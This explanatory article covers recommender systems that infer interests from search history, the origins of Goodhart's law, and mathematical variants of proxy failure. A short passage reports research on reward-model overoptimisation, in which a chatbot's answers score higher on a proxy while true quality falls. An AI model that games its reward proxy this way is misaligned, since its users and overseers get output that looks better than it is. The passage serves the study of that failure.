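# Recommendation from Search History and Goodhart's Law

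## What is the concern about predicting preferences from past searches?

The concern is that a record of someone's searches and clicks is only a stand-in for what they want, so a system can become very good at predicting the record and still serve the person badly. Search engines, video sites, news feeds and online shops choose what to show a person partly from what that person did before. They do this with a recommender system, software that selects or orders items by predicting how a given person will respond to them. One of its inputs is search history, the stored record of a person's queries and the results they clicked. When a search engine uses this record, two people who type the same words can get different results, which is called personalised search.

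Suppose a woman offers to read up on multiple sclerosis for a friend who has just learned that he may have it. She searches for the disease, and the results include a hospital's page on diagnosis and a headline saying that a tingling hand may be the first sign of something terrible. She clicks the headline, then two more like it. Over the following week, her news feed and video site fill with content about multiple sclerosis, then about other frightening diseases, and the tone gets steadily more alarming.

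Several different things may have gone wrong here, and they are easy to run together.

The software may have inferred her interests incorrectly. She isn't ill and has no lasting curiosity about neurology; she looked up the disease for a friend. This is an inference error, a factual mistake that more or better data can often correct. A well-built system will gradually give the topic less weight if she never looks it up again, and an option to mark the search as made for a friend could have prevented the mistake.

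The alarming headlines are a different problem, because the prediction may be perfectly right. If the system shows her a frightening headline, she will click it, this week and next week too. But if someone asks her on Sunday evening whether she is glad of the hour she spent, she may well say that it made her anxious and gave her nothing useful to tell her friend. The system correctly predicted behaviour that she didn't value. More data wouldn't fix this, because a more accurate model of her clicks would only make the system faster at finding headlines she can't resist.

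Unlike those two faults, damage from optimisation occurs only when someone is trying to push a number upward. Suppose a click on a medical story is at first a fair sign that the reader got something out of it, since most headlines describe the story. The site's engineers then keep whichever ranking changes increase clicks, and publishers notice which stories win the prominent places and rewrite their headlines to match. A year later, the winning headlines are the ones that best hide how thin the story is, so a click is a much weaker sign of benefit. Rewarding clicks has changed the relation between clicking and benefiting for all the site's readers. If the engineers had counted clicks without acting on the count, publishers would have had no reason to chase them.

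These faults all produce a feed full of frightening health stories, so someone who sees such a feed can't tell from it alone which fault is responsible. Each fault needs a different repair. Letting the woman delete her query would address the inference error but leave the headlines unchanged.

### Behaviour as a stand-in for value

Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as clicks and minutes watched, that a service treats as a sign of preference although the person never gave it as a rating. Engagement is a broader measure of interaction with a service: clicks, queries, time spent, likes, comments and shares. User value is how well an item or a service serves the person in their own considered judgement, roughly the answer the woman would give on Sunday evening. Services usually don't measure it. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure, and in this field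 engagement is the usual proxy for user value.

Using a proxy is fine in itself, and doctors do it when they take a patient's temperature. But it also matters whose goal the proxy represents. A company that makes its money from advertising has its own reasons to want users to spend more time on its service, whether or not that time does them any good.

Services rely on behaviour mainly because there is so much of it. Someone who runs ten searches a day leaves 1,800 queries in 180 days, along with a record of which results they opened and which they skipped, all without extra effort. Few people rate what they read or watch. Many never fill in a form that asks for their interests, and the answers go out of date for those who do. Behavioural data covers nearly every user and stays current. Engineers therefore often have to choose between an imperfect sign of preference and none at all, and it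 is reasonable to use the imperfect one. The problem starts when services rely on it too heavily.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for damage caused by optimising, comes from central banking. Charles Goodhart is a British economist who joined the Bank of England in 1968. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable, that is, whether the amount people and firms held moved steadily with incomes and interest rates. His results, which the Bank published in 1970, suggested that the relation was quite stable both for M1, a narrow measure of money, and for £M3, a broad one that also included interest-bearing deposits.

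The Bank used this finding as one argument for ending its direct limits on bank lending. If the relation was stable, changing interest rates would be enough to control money. After the new regime began in 1971, banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money in a bank. In 1972 and 1973, broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart's equation for it broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it, though the equation for M1 kept working.

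Goodhart was intrigued that other countries showed a similar pattern. Equations of this kind failed in most of the developed world between 1972 and 1974, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the central bank's preferred indicator. He made a joke of this in a footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. As usually worded, the joke is that any statistical pattern that has looked regular so far "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. Goodhart admits he finds it slightly odd that his public reputation rests on a minor footnote.

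The best-known version of Goodhart's law came two decades later, from writers interested in audits and league tables. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The following year, in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the wording most people remember: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart had been discussing governments and a statistical relation between economic quantities, but Hoskin and Strathern extended the law to any measure, and people have this broader version in mind when they apply it to clicks.

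Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had meanwhile reached a closely related law by studying social programmes. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats the two men's discoveries as independent and Campbell's as the earlier. Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the activity it tracks. In one of his cases, a school experiment in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to items on the final test. The scores stopped showing what the children knew, and the lessons got worse. Campbell thought the same tests might be good indicators in a school where teachers were aiming at general competence.

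Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. Officials guarded the vote count elaborately and the census hardly at all, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had until recently made almost no use of the census, so nobody had much reason to tamper with it. Similarly, publishers have little reason to manipulate a log of clicks that no one acts on, but they have more reason once the log determines who gets the top of the page.

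Goodhart's law is a tendency that people have noticed in many places, not a theorem derived from stated assumptions. It doesn't specify how much pressure on a measure is too much, or how far the measure will deteriorate. Its founders were modest about the evidence. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person post on a central-banking blog, apparently written by Goodhart himself, attributes the remark to "some limited empirical observation". Campbell conceded that his examples were mostly anecdotes, and a few official statistics, including the cost-of-living index, seemed to him fairly resistant to distortion.

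The original British case is also more complicated than the slogan. Goodhart blamed the surge in money on the change of regime, while his critics blamed lax policy. The case also shows that a measure can lose its exact relation to a goal and still carry a good deal of information about it. £M3 was still useful when Goodhart's equation failed, since its rise and fall came before the rise and fall of inflation. This left most British monetarists more convinced than ever that broad money was the number to watch.

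Wider use has also made the law vaguer. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suggest that the term may have become ambiguous, and they separate several ways in which a proxy can fail. Still, their general description fits recommender systems well. They describe a metric that can improve a system but is used so heavily that pushing it further does no good, or does harm. On that description, the early gains are real. An engineer who saw clicks and user value rise together in the first year was right, but she would have to check whether they still do in the fifth. That is harder for her than it was for Goodhart, because he could compare the money figures with published statistics on incomes and inflation, and nobody publishes statistics on user value.

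### How search became personal

Google's history shows how a service comes to lean on behaviour by degrees. The company began testing personalised search in March 2004 and launched it in April 2005 as a service separate from its ordinary search page. That November it made the feature part of ordinary search for people with Google accounts. (Accounts of the dates differ: Search Engine Roundtable's *SEOs Freak Out* (2009) has Google starting to personalise by search history, for people who had logged in, only in February 2007.)

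On 4 December 2009 Google extended personalised search to people who had not logged in, using a cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a returning browser. According to eWeek's *Google opens personalized results to all*, Google stored up to 180 days of queries and clicked results for each cookie, and anyone who didn't want personalised results now had to opt out. Google spokesman Nathan Tyler told The New York Times, in *Google Expands User Profiling*, that the benefits for signed-in users had been "so great we want to extend those same benefits to everyone". Privacy advocates objected that people had been able to limit what Google collected by searching without logging in. The broader worry, that personalisation would shut people into a "filter bubble" of material they found agreeable, became famous soon afterwards.

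The cookie also introduced a new source of inference error, because it identifies a browser, which several people may share. On a family computer, a teenager's searches could change the results a parent saw the next day. Users could switch the feature off or delete the signed-out history, but Search Engine Land's *Google Now Personalizes Everyone’s Search Results* pointed out that they couldn't view it, so a parent who got strange results couldn't check which past searches had caused them.

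In search, at least, the query limits such errors because it mostly determines the order of results, which history then adjusts. Search Engine Land gives the example of a person whose past behaviour boosts Amazon in their later results. If that person searches for a plumber, Amazon is so irrelevant that the boost makes no difference. If Amazon was already close to making the first page for a query, the boost may move it there.

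Search history now affects much more than search results. It helps determine the videos on YouTube's home page, the stories in Google's Discover feed on phones and the advertisements that follow people from site to site, and some AI assistants can use it too. People see most of this without typing a request. When the woman in the example next searches for a plumber, her week of reading about multiple sclerosis will hardly affect the results, because they depend almost entirely on the word "plumber". But when she opens a feed, the software has little besides her record to go on.

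## How does a system infer interests from a search history?

A system infers interests by logging a person's queries and the results they clicked, turning that log into numbers, and combining the numbers into a profile. It then scores each candidate, such as a web page, a news story or a video, by how well it matches the profile, and ranks the candidates from best match to worst. The methods have changed a good deal since the early 2000s, but most of them follow these steps.

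### From a log to a ranking

A simple system might describe everything with two numbers, one for health and one for travel. Suppose the woman who looked up multiple sclerosis for her friend has made only three searches. Her search for beaches in Crete gets (0, 1) because it is all travel, her search for seasickness on Greek ferries gets (0.2, 0.8), and her search for multiple sclerosis gets (1, 0). Her profile is the average of the three, (0.4, 0.6).

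To score a page, the system multiplies the page's health number by her health number, does the same for travel, and adds the two products. This sum is called a dot product. A beach guide at (0, 1) scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A page on travel insurance at (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5, and a clinic's page at (1, 0) scores 0.4. If the system needs probabilities, it can apply a softmax, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

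| Page | Score | Probability | Score without the health search | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach guide | 0.6 | 37% | 0.9 | 47% |
| Travel insurance | 0.5 | 33% | 0.5 | 32% |
| Clinic page | 0.4 | 30% | 0.1 | 21% |

The last two columns leave out the search for multiple sclerosis. That one search supplied five sixths of her health number, and without it the clinic's page drops from 30 per cent to 21. Every step of the calculation was correct, and (1, 0) fairly describes the query, but it misrepresents the woman who typed it.

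Working systems often use hundreds of numbers where this one uses two. Software learns the numbers from data, so that items people use in similar ways end up with similar numbers. No engineer labels the numbers "health" or "travel". Engineers call such a list an embedding.

### What goes into a profile

Researchers first wanted profiles to help with vague queries. Someone who types "IR" may want information retrieval (the study of search engines), infrared light or the share price of Ingersoll-Rand. Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2005), in *Personalizing Search via Automated Analysis of Interests and Activities*, tried to settle such cases with a profile drawn from almost everything on a person's computer, including emails, calendar entries and documents as well as web pages and past queries. Their program compared how common each word was in the person's own files with how common it was on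 the web, and gave the word this weight:

log [ (r + 0.5)(N − n + 0.5) / ((n + 0.5)(R − r + 0.5)) ]

Here R is the number of documents the person has, and r is the number of those that contain the word. N and n are the same counts for the web. To score a page, the system multiplies each word's weight by the number of times the word appears and adds up the results. Suppose "retrieval" occurs in 2,000 of a researcher's 20,000 documents but in only one web page in 10,000. Its weight is about 7, using natural logarithms, whereas a word equally common in both collections gets about 0. When this researcher searches for "IR", pages that mention retrieval move up in the results.

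To test the method, 15 Microsoft employees rated the top 50 results for about ten queries each, which left 131 usable queries. The profile ranked results better as it drew on more of a person's files, and combining the best profile's ranking with the search engine's was slightly better than using the search engine's ranking alone. But a profile made only from past queries did no better than no profile.

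That could have been a quirk of the small sample, but a much larger study at Yahoo ran into the same limit. *Exploiting Search History of Users for News Personalization* (Bai, Cambazoglu et al., 2017) used search logs to choose news stories. It gives the example of a European who reads only football news but is planning a trip to the United States. A story about new American entry rules could matter a great deal to her, but only her searches for flights would suggest it, not her reading on the news site.

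Bai and colleagues built each search profile by counting words, with more weight for rarer ones. They scored stories by cosine similarity, a dot product adjusted so that a profile or story doesn't score higher merely for containing more words. They studied about 70,000 people who had each made at least 1,000 searches in three months. Even for these heavy searchers, adding the query words to Yahoo's existing profile of news reading made no significant difference. Also adding the titles of the top ten results for each query raised the average ranking score from 0.522 to 0.545, where 1 means that every story the person clicked was at the top of the list. The improvement became reliable only with about 300 searches per person, or roughly three a day for three months.

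The result titles add information that short queries lack, but they went into the profile whether or not the person had clicked on them, so the profile partly describes what the search engine returned. If the woman's search brings up a headline about a tingling hand, "tingling" enters her profile even if she scrolls past it.

Clicks give another way to fill out a bare query, because they show which of several results the person picked. Qiu and Cho (2006), in *Automatic Identification of User Interest For Personalized Search*, described each person by 16 numbers adding up to 1, one for each main topic in the Open Directory, a catalogue of websites. They assumed that a person picks a topic in proportion to their interest in it, searches within that topic, and clicks mostly on the pages near the top. In symbols, the chance of visiting page p is

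V(p) = sum over topics i of T(i) × S_i(p)^(9/4)

where T(i) is the person's interest in topic i, and S_i(p) is the page's importance within the topic, judged by the links that lead to it. The power of 9/4 reflects how strongly clicks favour high-ranked pages. The computer knows the clicks and the links, so it can work backwards and find the interests that would make the observed clicks most probable.

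For a new query, the method scores a page p by adding up T(i) × P(query | i) × S_i(p) over the topics, where T(i) is the user's interest in topic i, P(query | i) is how likely someone interested in that topic is to type the query, and S_i(p) is the page's standing in the topic. For example, an IT specialist whose interests are 0.2 business and 0.8 computing might type "office". If the word is equally likely under both topics, a page's standing in computing counts four times as much as its standing in business. For "C++ programming", P(query | i) is close to zero for business, so the profile makes little difference.

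Qiu and Cho tested their method mainly on simulated users. For a user with three interests and 100 clicks, the estimated profile was off by about 30 per cent, but only 5 per cent of the pairs of pages in the top 20 were in the wrong order. This suggests that a rough profile can be good enough for ranking. However, the simulated users were designed to click only within topics that interested them, so the simulation couldn't show how the method handles other searches, such as looking up a disease for a friend.

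### Recent searches and older ones

Whoever builds a profile must also decide how much an old search should count. Bennett, White and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling the Impact of Short- and Long-Term Behavior on Search Personalization*, studied this using eight weeks of Bing logs from July and August 2011, covering about 155,000 regular users. They compared a profile of the user's current session with a profile of everything before it. A session ended after 30 minutes without activity.

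For each result, they calculated how often the user had clicked the same page before and how closely its topics matched those of pages the user had clicked. They calculated these measures over all the user's past queries, and again over those that matched the current query or were broader or narrower than it. Some versions weighted every past query equally, while others reduced the weight by 5 per cent for each query further back, so a query counted about half as much as one made fourteen queries later. They then trained a learning algorithm on the logs to combine the measures, 102 in the fullest version, and used it to reorder Bing's top ten results.

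Older history helped most at the start of a session, when the system had little else to use. Recent searches mattered more as the session continued, and by the fifth query they accounted for half of the gain from personalisation. The algorithm did best when it could weigh recent and older behaviour separately for each query. Bennett and colleagues suggest this is because a person's task is sometimes untypical of them, and the system should then ignore their history.

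Reading up on a friend's illness is a task of that kind. If the woman types "MS" a few minutes after her first search, the system can infer from the session that she probably means multiple sclerosis and not Microsoft or Mississippi. This works even though she is searching on someone else's behalf. A month later, the same searches would be poor evidence of what she wants to read over breakfast.

Bai and colleagues found that older searches were less useful for ranking news. Compared with using no search profile, a profile built from the most recent month of searches raised the ranking score to 0.540, while a profile built from a single month half a year earlier lowered it to 0.511.

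Both studies used clicks to judge whether a ranking was good. Bennett and colleagues counted a click as satisfied if the person clicked nothing else for at least 30 seconds, or if it was the last click of the session. The rule is sensible because people who return from a page within seconds have usually found it useless, and it let the researchers assess millions of searches without surveying users. But it also counts someone as satisfied if they spend five minutes on a frightening page, or click one last useless result and give up. Because the researchers used these labels to both train and test the algorithm, the reported gains are in predicting clicks that meet this rule.

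### Choosing videos without a query

YouTube's home page has no query to limit the damage from a bad profile. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described how the company chose videos at the time. It used two neural networks, which are programs that learn a calculation from examples by adjusting a large set of numerical weights. One network cut millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates, and the other ranked them.

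The candidate network had an embedding for each video and each search term. It averaged the embeddings of the videos a person had recently watched, and separately averaged those of their recent search terms, much as the toy system averaged three queries. It combined these averages with details such as the person's region, device and age to produce one embedding for the person. A softmax over dot products then gave the probability that each video would be the next one watched.

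To train the network, the engineers picked a video someone had watched, hid everything the person did afterwards, and had the network predict that video from the person's earlier activity. They took the same number of examples from each user so that the heaviest viewers wouldn't dominate what the network learned.

Engineers train the model to predict the next video in the hope that it will also learn to choose good videos for a home page. Covington and colleagues call this kind of substitute task a surrogate problem. Success at the first task didn't always carry over to the second. Someone who has just searched for Taylor Swift will very probably watch a Taylor Swift video next, because they are about to click a search result. A model given that search would predict those videos and usually be right. But filling the home page with them would repeat the search results, and such recommendations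 performed very badly.

The engineers responded by giving the network only an unordered average of the search terms, so it could not identify the latest search. *Covington 2016*, a set of notes on the paper, calls withholding the order counter-intuitive, and it is if one expects extra information always to improve a model. Here, including the order improved the predictions but made the recommendations worse.

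YouTube could detect this failure because people ignored the recommendations. It would have had no such warning if people had clicked on them and regretted it.

The second network ranked the few hundred candidates. Ranking them by the chance of a click would have favoured videos with misleading titles, and YouTube had by then switched its main measure from views to watch time. The network therefore estimated the watch time each showing of a video would produce, using weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression would estimate the odds of a click, which are the number of clicks divided by the number of showings without a click. YouTube instead weighted each click by the time the person then watched, and gave each showing without a click a weight of one. The odds became total watch time divided by the number of showings without a click, which is close to the average watch time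 per showing when most showings bring no click.

Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. The first has a lurid title, and 100 people click it but leave after half a minute on average. Its weighted odds are 50 minutes of watch time divided by the 900 impressions without a click, or about 0.06. Only 40 people click the second, but they stay for six minutes on average, so its weighted odds are 240 divided by 960, or 0.25. YouTube's method therefore ranks the lurid video second, although a ranking by clicks would put it first.

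This is a real improvement on counting clicks, but watch time is still a form of engagement, and six minutes watched in dread add as much to the total as six minutes enjoyed. (YouTube later described adding a model that predicts how viewers would answer a survey about whether their time was well spent.)

### Language models as recommenders

Recommenders of the 2016 kind keep a separate embedding for each video in an enormous table. They are good at memorising which people watched which videos, but they need huge amounts of data, and a new video has no viewing record to learn from. YouTube has since adapted a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to the same job. Language models learn to continue a sequence of text, and a team from Google DeepMind and YouTube trained one to continue a sequence of videos (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025, *PLUM*). YouTube now uses it to find candidates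 among long and short videos.

The model represents each video by a Semantic ID, a short series of code symbols computed from the video's content, such as its text, images and sound. The first symbols identify a broad kind of video and the later ones narrow it down, so two volleyball videos might begin with the same symbols. The codes also reflect viewing behaviour, because training pushed videos that people often watch in the same sitting towards similar codes.

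The team then trained an existing language model further. Half the examples were watch histories, including how long the person had watched each video and how long ago. The other half linked the codes to titles, topics and transcripts, so that the model could connect a code with ordinary words. Finally, the team trained the model to generate the code of the video a person had clicked, given that person's history and situation. This training gave some clicks more weight than others, using a reward that the engineers had designed by hand. In use, the model generates several codes, and YouTube looks up the matching videos. Fewer than 5 per cent of the codes match no real video.

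AI Engineer's *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube* (2025) recounts an example from a talk by Devansh Tandon of YouTube, in which a viewer in the United States is watching Olympic highlights on an Android phone. The older system suggested more men's track races, while the new model, whose prompt included the viewer's demographic details and last fifty videos, suggested women's races. Tandon called the model YouTube's biggest improvement in recommendation quality in several years, but he gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement is or what YouTube means by quality. At the time of the talk, the model supplied candidate videos, and its use for ranking them was still experimental.

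Tandon said that this model learned from sequences of watched videos, not from searches paired with what people watched afterwards. His team also tried having a model write search queries to find suitable videos, but the results weren't good enough.

Other groups have applied the approach to shopping and search. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), which concerns the side effects of further training on such models, cites several of these systems along with PLUM, which had by then appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 ACM Web Conference. PLUM still learns from clicked videos, as its predecessors learned from watched ones. Language models may well be better at connecting a video about Wimbledon with one about the Australian Open, but they can't recover a reason for someone's behaviour that the person never gave.

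### What a search cannot show

A search log rarely shows who a search was for. People look things up for their children, parents, customers and friends, and the wording only occasionally shows this, as in "how to help a friend with multiple sclerosis". Even a long log may not make this clear, because a nurse who looks up a different disease for a different patient every day leaves a log much like that of someone with a constant fear of illness.

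The log also doesn't show whether the person's need has been met. When the searches stop, the person may have found the answer, given up or asked a neighbour. In Android Authority's *I want the YouTube algorithm to stop doing this one annoying thing* (2025), a columnist complained that YouTube couldn't detect when a search had served only a temporary need. Shopping makes the problem worse. Someone comparing washing machines searches most intensely just before buying one, so a system that waits for strong evidence of interest will have it at about the time the interest ends. Giving less weight to older searches helps, but a single rate of decay can't suit every subject, because a person may need information about a dripping tap for an hour and about a chronic illness for life.

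The log also doesn't distinguish liking from worry or curiosity. In the toy system, a search about a disease adds to the health number in the same way whether the person is studying medicine, fears the diagnosis or has just seen a film about it. People also search for politicians they dislike and crimes that horrify them, and a profile of topics counts all of this as interest. The wording sometimes helps, since "am I dying" suggests worry, but a student and a frightened patient could both search for "multiple sclerosis symptoms".

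The mistake about the friend's illness should fade as the woman searches for other things, and the mistake about washing machines should fade once the person has bought one. A mistake caused by worry is harder to correct, because someone who is afraid of a disease may click on many pages about it, and each click raises the score of the next page.

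## How can a proxy fail once a system optimises it?

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four variants of Goodhart's law, each a way that a proxy can fail. In the regressional variant, picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors. In the extremal variant, the highest scores lie outside the range where anyone checked the proxy. In the causal variant, acting on the proxy breaks its connection to the goal. In the adversarial variant, other people manipulate the proxy. The variants often occur together, but distinguishing them is useful because the others can do much more harm than the regressional variant, which does little on its own.

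### The four variants

In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, someone cares about a goal but can see only a proxy for it, so they set a threshold and keep whatever scores above it. This selection is enough to produce the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law. The causal variant also requires the person to change something in the world, and the adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals.

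The regressional variant arises because a proxy equals the goal plus some error, and a very high score usually comes partly from each. Suppose a service ranks a man's interests by how often he searched for each topic last month, and chess comes first with 40 searches. He likes chess, but he also searched for it because of an argument about castling and to help his nephew with a school project on Bobby Fischer. Without those extra searches, another topic might have come first. The count therefore probably overstates his interest in chess, and next month's will probably be lower. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable, since any inexact measure diverges from its goal at the extremes.

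The extremal variant arises when selection reaches scores so unusual that the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose that, among people who search for headaches up to five times a week, those who search more are happier with the health articles they get, because many of them are managing migraines. A system trained on these people will send the most articles to someone who searches for headaches 80 times in one night. That person is probably panicking, and the articles may well make the panic worse. The engineers may have fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line for a curved relation, or the relation itself may change beyond some number of searches. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

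In the causal variant, someone who relies on the proxy intervenes to raise it, but the intervention doesn't raise the goal. People who search for recipes a lot tend to enjoy cooking videos, because a love of cooking leads to both. Suppose a service hopes to increase enjoyment by suggesting recipe searches under the search box. People tap the suggestions and the number of recipe searches doubles, but their love of cooking doesn't change, and a recipe search is now weaker evidence that someone wants cooking videos. Searches can even increase because the service got worse, as when a bug in Bing's ranking led people to search more.

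In the adversarial variant, someone other than the system's owner causes the failure. Suppose a seller of vitamin pills learns that a shopping site treats a search for a brand name as strong evidence of interest. The seller prints an offer on its packets that gives people a chance to win a holiday if they search for the brand. Thousands of people do so, and the site recommends the pills to all of them. This seller already had its own aims, but sometimes the owner of the measure creates the motive by paying for results. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cases cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

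*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the classification's adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that its regressional category doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit. Goodhart described an equation that stopped working, whereas in the regressional case the proxy is as good as it ever was and the only mistake is to take its highest scores at face value.

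### Choosing the best of a hundred

A little algebra shows how mild the regressional variant is. Let V be the value of an item to a person, measured so that it follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The system has access only to P = V + E, where the error E is also normal, with mean 0 and variance s². E is independent of V, so good items get no more and no less error than bad ones.

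If an item has the score P, then any candidate value V requires an error of P − V. The likelihood of the two together is proportional to

exp(−V² / 2) × exp(−(P − V)² / (2s²))

This is another bell curve in V, so its average lies at its peak. To find the peak, set the derivative of the exponent to zero. That gives V = (P − V) / s², and rearranging gives

expected V given P = P / (1 + s²)

When s = 1, the expected value is half the score, because value and error then have identical distributions and so contribute equally to the score on average.

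Suppose the system chooses the item with the highest P from a list of 100. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.51. P has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its spread is about 1.41 times as large, and the top score averages about 3.55. The chosen item's value averages half of this, about 1.77. Ranking by V directly would give an average of 2.51, and picking at random would give 0. The table gives the same calculation for shorter and longer lists.

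| Items to choose from | Average top score | Average value of that item | Average value if the system could see V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The score increasingly overstates the value as the list grows, but the value also keeps rising. If this were the only fault in a recommender system, the service should still recommend whatever scored highest, but expect less value than the score indicates.

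Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, think the regressional variant is the easiest to beat, and they advise readers to "just use Bayes", that is, to work back from the score to the likely value as above. Dividing every score by 2 leaves the order of the list unchanged, but the correction changes it when some scores are noisier than others. A new video with a score of 3 and an error variance of 4 has an expected value of 0.6. An established one with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.6, so it should come first.

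The formula can also help detect a worse problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived it for a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. They pointed out that if errors of this kind were the only problem, the true quality of the answers would have to rise whenever the score rose. In their experiments, a separate model served as the true judge. As the chatbot's answers scored higher on the reward model, the judge's scores rose at first and then fell, so some other fault had to be involved. They mainly suspected the extremal variant. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model would keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length had stopped helping.

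### When the highest scores are mostly error

The reassuring result depends on how the error is distributed. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would allow. (Formally, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.) Wealth has a heavy tail, unlike height, so a room of a hundred people may contain someone much more than ten times as rich as the average, but never someone ten times as tall. The error in watch time could plausibly have a heavy tail too. Most people watch a video for a little more or less time than it deserved, but occasionally a viewer falls asleep and leaves the tablet playing for eight hours.

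Suppose an item's score is its value plus an error, and the item scores 10. If value and error are both normal with variance 1, a value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10, because two fairly large deviations are much more likely than one very large one. The high score is then good evidence of value. But if the error has a heavy tail, with the likelihood of a large error x falling off as 1/x⁴, a value of 0 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split. The same score is then evidence of an unusually large error.

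Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the selection threshold far enough brings the expected value of the items above it back to the average for all items, which is no better than picking at random. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the expected value instead keeps growing as the threshold rises.

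El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine whether a higher score on the measure still goes with a higher value among the top-scoring fraction of items. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation disappears, so that pushing the measure further is useless, and strong if it reverses. Their main theorems assume that the measure's error is independent of value, and the result depends on the shapes of both distributions.

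When the measure and the goal are both normally distributed, their correlation falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If their overall correlation is 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formula implies that the measure remains useful until one selects about the top item in 50 billion.

The results are much worse when value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, so that the likelihood of an error of size x falls as some power of x. As selection gets stricter, average value first rises, then drops sharply back to what a random choice would give. Along the way, the correlation within the top group turns negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, which most engineers would consider high, the limit is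 about the top 49 per cent.

The correlation can reverse even when error falls equally on good and bad items, because a power-law error that clears a higher threshold tends to overshoot it by more. Suppose that errors above some level x exceed it by a third of x on average, and that the bar is a score of 4. An excellent item with a value of 1 needs an error of at least 3 to clear the bar, and will overshoot by 1 on average, for a score of 5. A worthless item needs an error of at least 4 and will overshoot by 1.33 on average, for a score of 5.33. Few items of either kind clear the bar, but among those that do, the worthless ones score higher on average.

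However, value can have a heavy tail as well. If a few videos are worth far more to a person than all the others, strict selection may be the best way to find them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when value and error both follow power laws and value has the thicker tail, the measure becomes an excellent guide to value among the highest-scoring items. When error has the thicker tail, the relation eventually reverses, but this can require much stricter selection. In one of their illustrations, the reversal appears only when selecting about the top item in four million. A service would therefore need to know which tail is thicker, but it usually observes neither value nor error directly.

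### When bad items attract the most error

If a proxy's error is independent of how good an item is, a good item is always at least as likely as a bad one to score above the cutoff. Even very strict selection therefore does no worse, on average, than choosing at random. If a feed leaves people worse off than a random feed would, it must have some fault other than independent error.

A proxy may fail because its error depends on the true value of the item. For example, a misleading headline helps the thinnest stories most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an extreme case in which errors average zero and are equally variable at every level of value, but have a thicker tail for worse items. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the chosen items falls without limit. The usual checks for bias and spread would not detect this problem.

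Dependence can do damage without a heavy tail, too. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exactly right for very good and very bad items but has normal errors, with a variance of 4, for items whose value lies between −1 and 1. When the bar is very high, nearly everything above it comes from the mediocre middle, because a large error on an ordinary item is more common than a truly extraordinary one. (They put the expected value at 0 in the limit. The arithmetic seems to give 1, the top of the middle band, but either way strict selection fails to find the extraordinary items.)

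Dependence between value and error isn't always harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that when the two are normal and correlated, and value varies more than error, expected value keeps rising with the measure, as it did in the choice from a hundred. They also construct a case where error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when value is smallest. Pushing the measure up then drives value down to its minimum. Value falls faster in this example when the error's tail is lighter, so the heaviness of the tail alone is a poor guide to the danger once error and value are linked.

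Finding out which of these cases describes a given recommender requires data. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models for chatbots and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed, including an approximately normal distribution over 16,000 chatbot-generated texts. They took this as a sign that the errors were also light-tailed, though probably not independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

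### A simulated user who gets used to things

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a simulation in which the recommendations themselves create the discrepancy. Each item is a number, and the user has an intrinsic preference of 0.2. The algorithm starts at 0 and recommends one item per round for 100 rounds. After each item, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the algorithm moves in that direction by ω/t, where t is the round number and ω is a setting that scales the step size.

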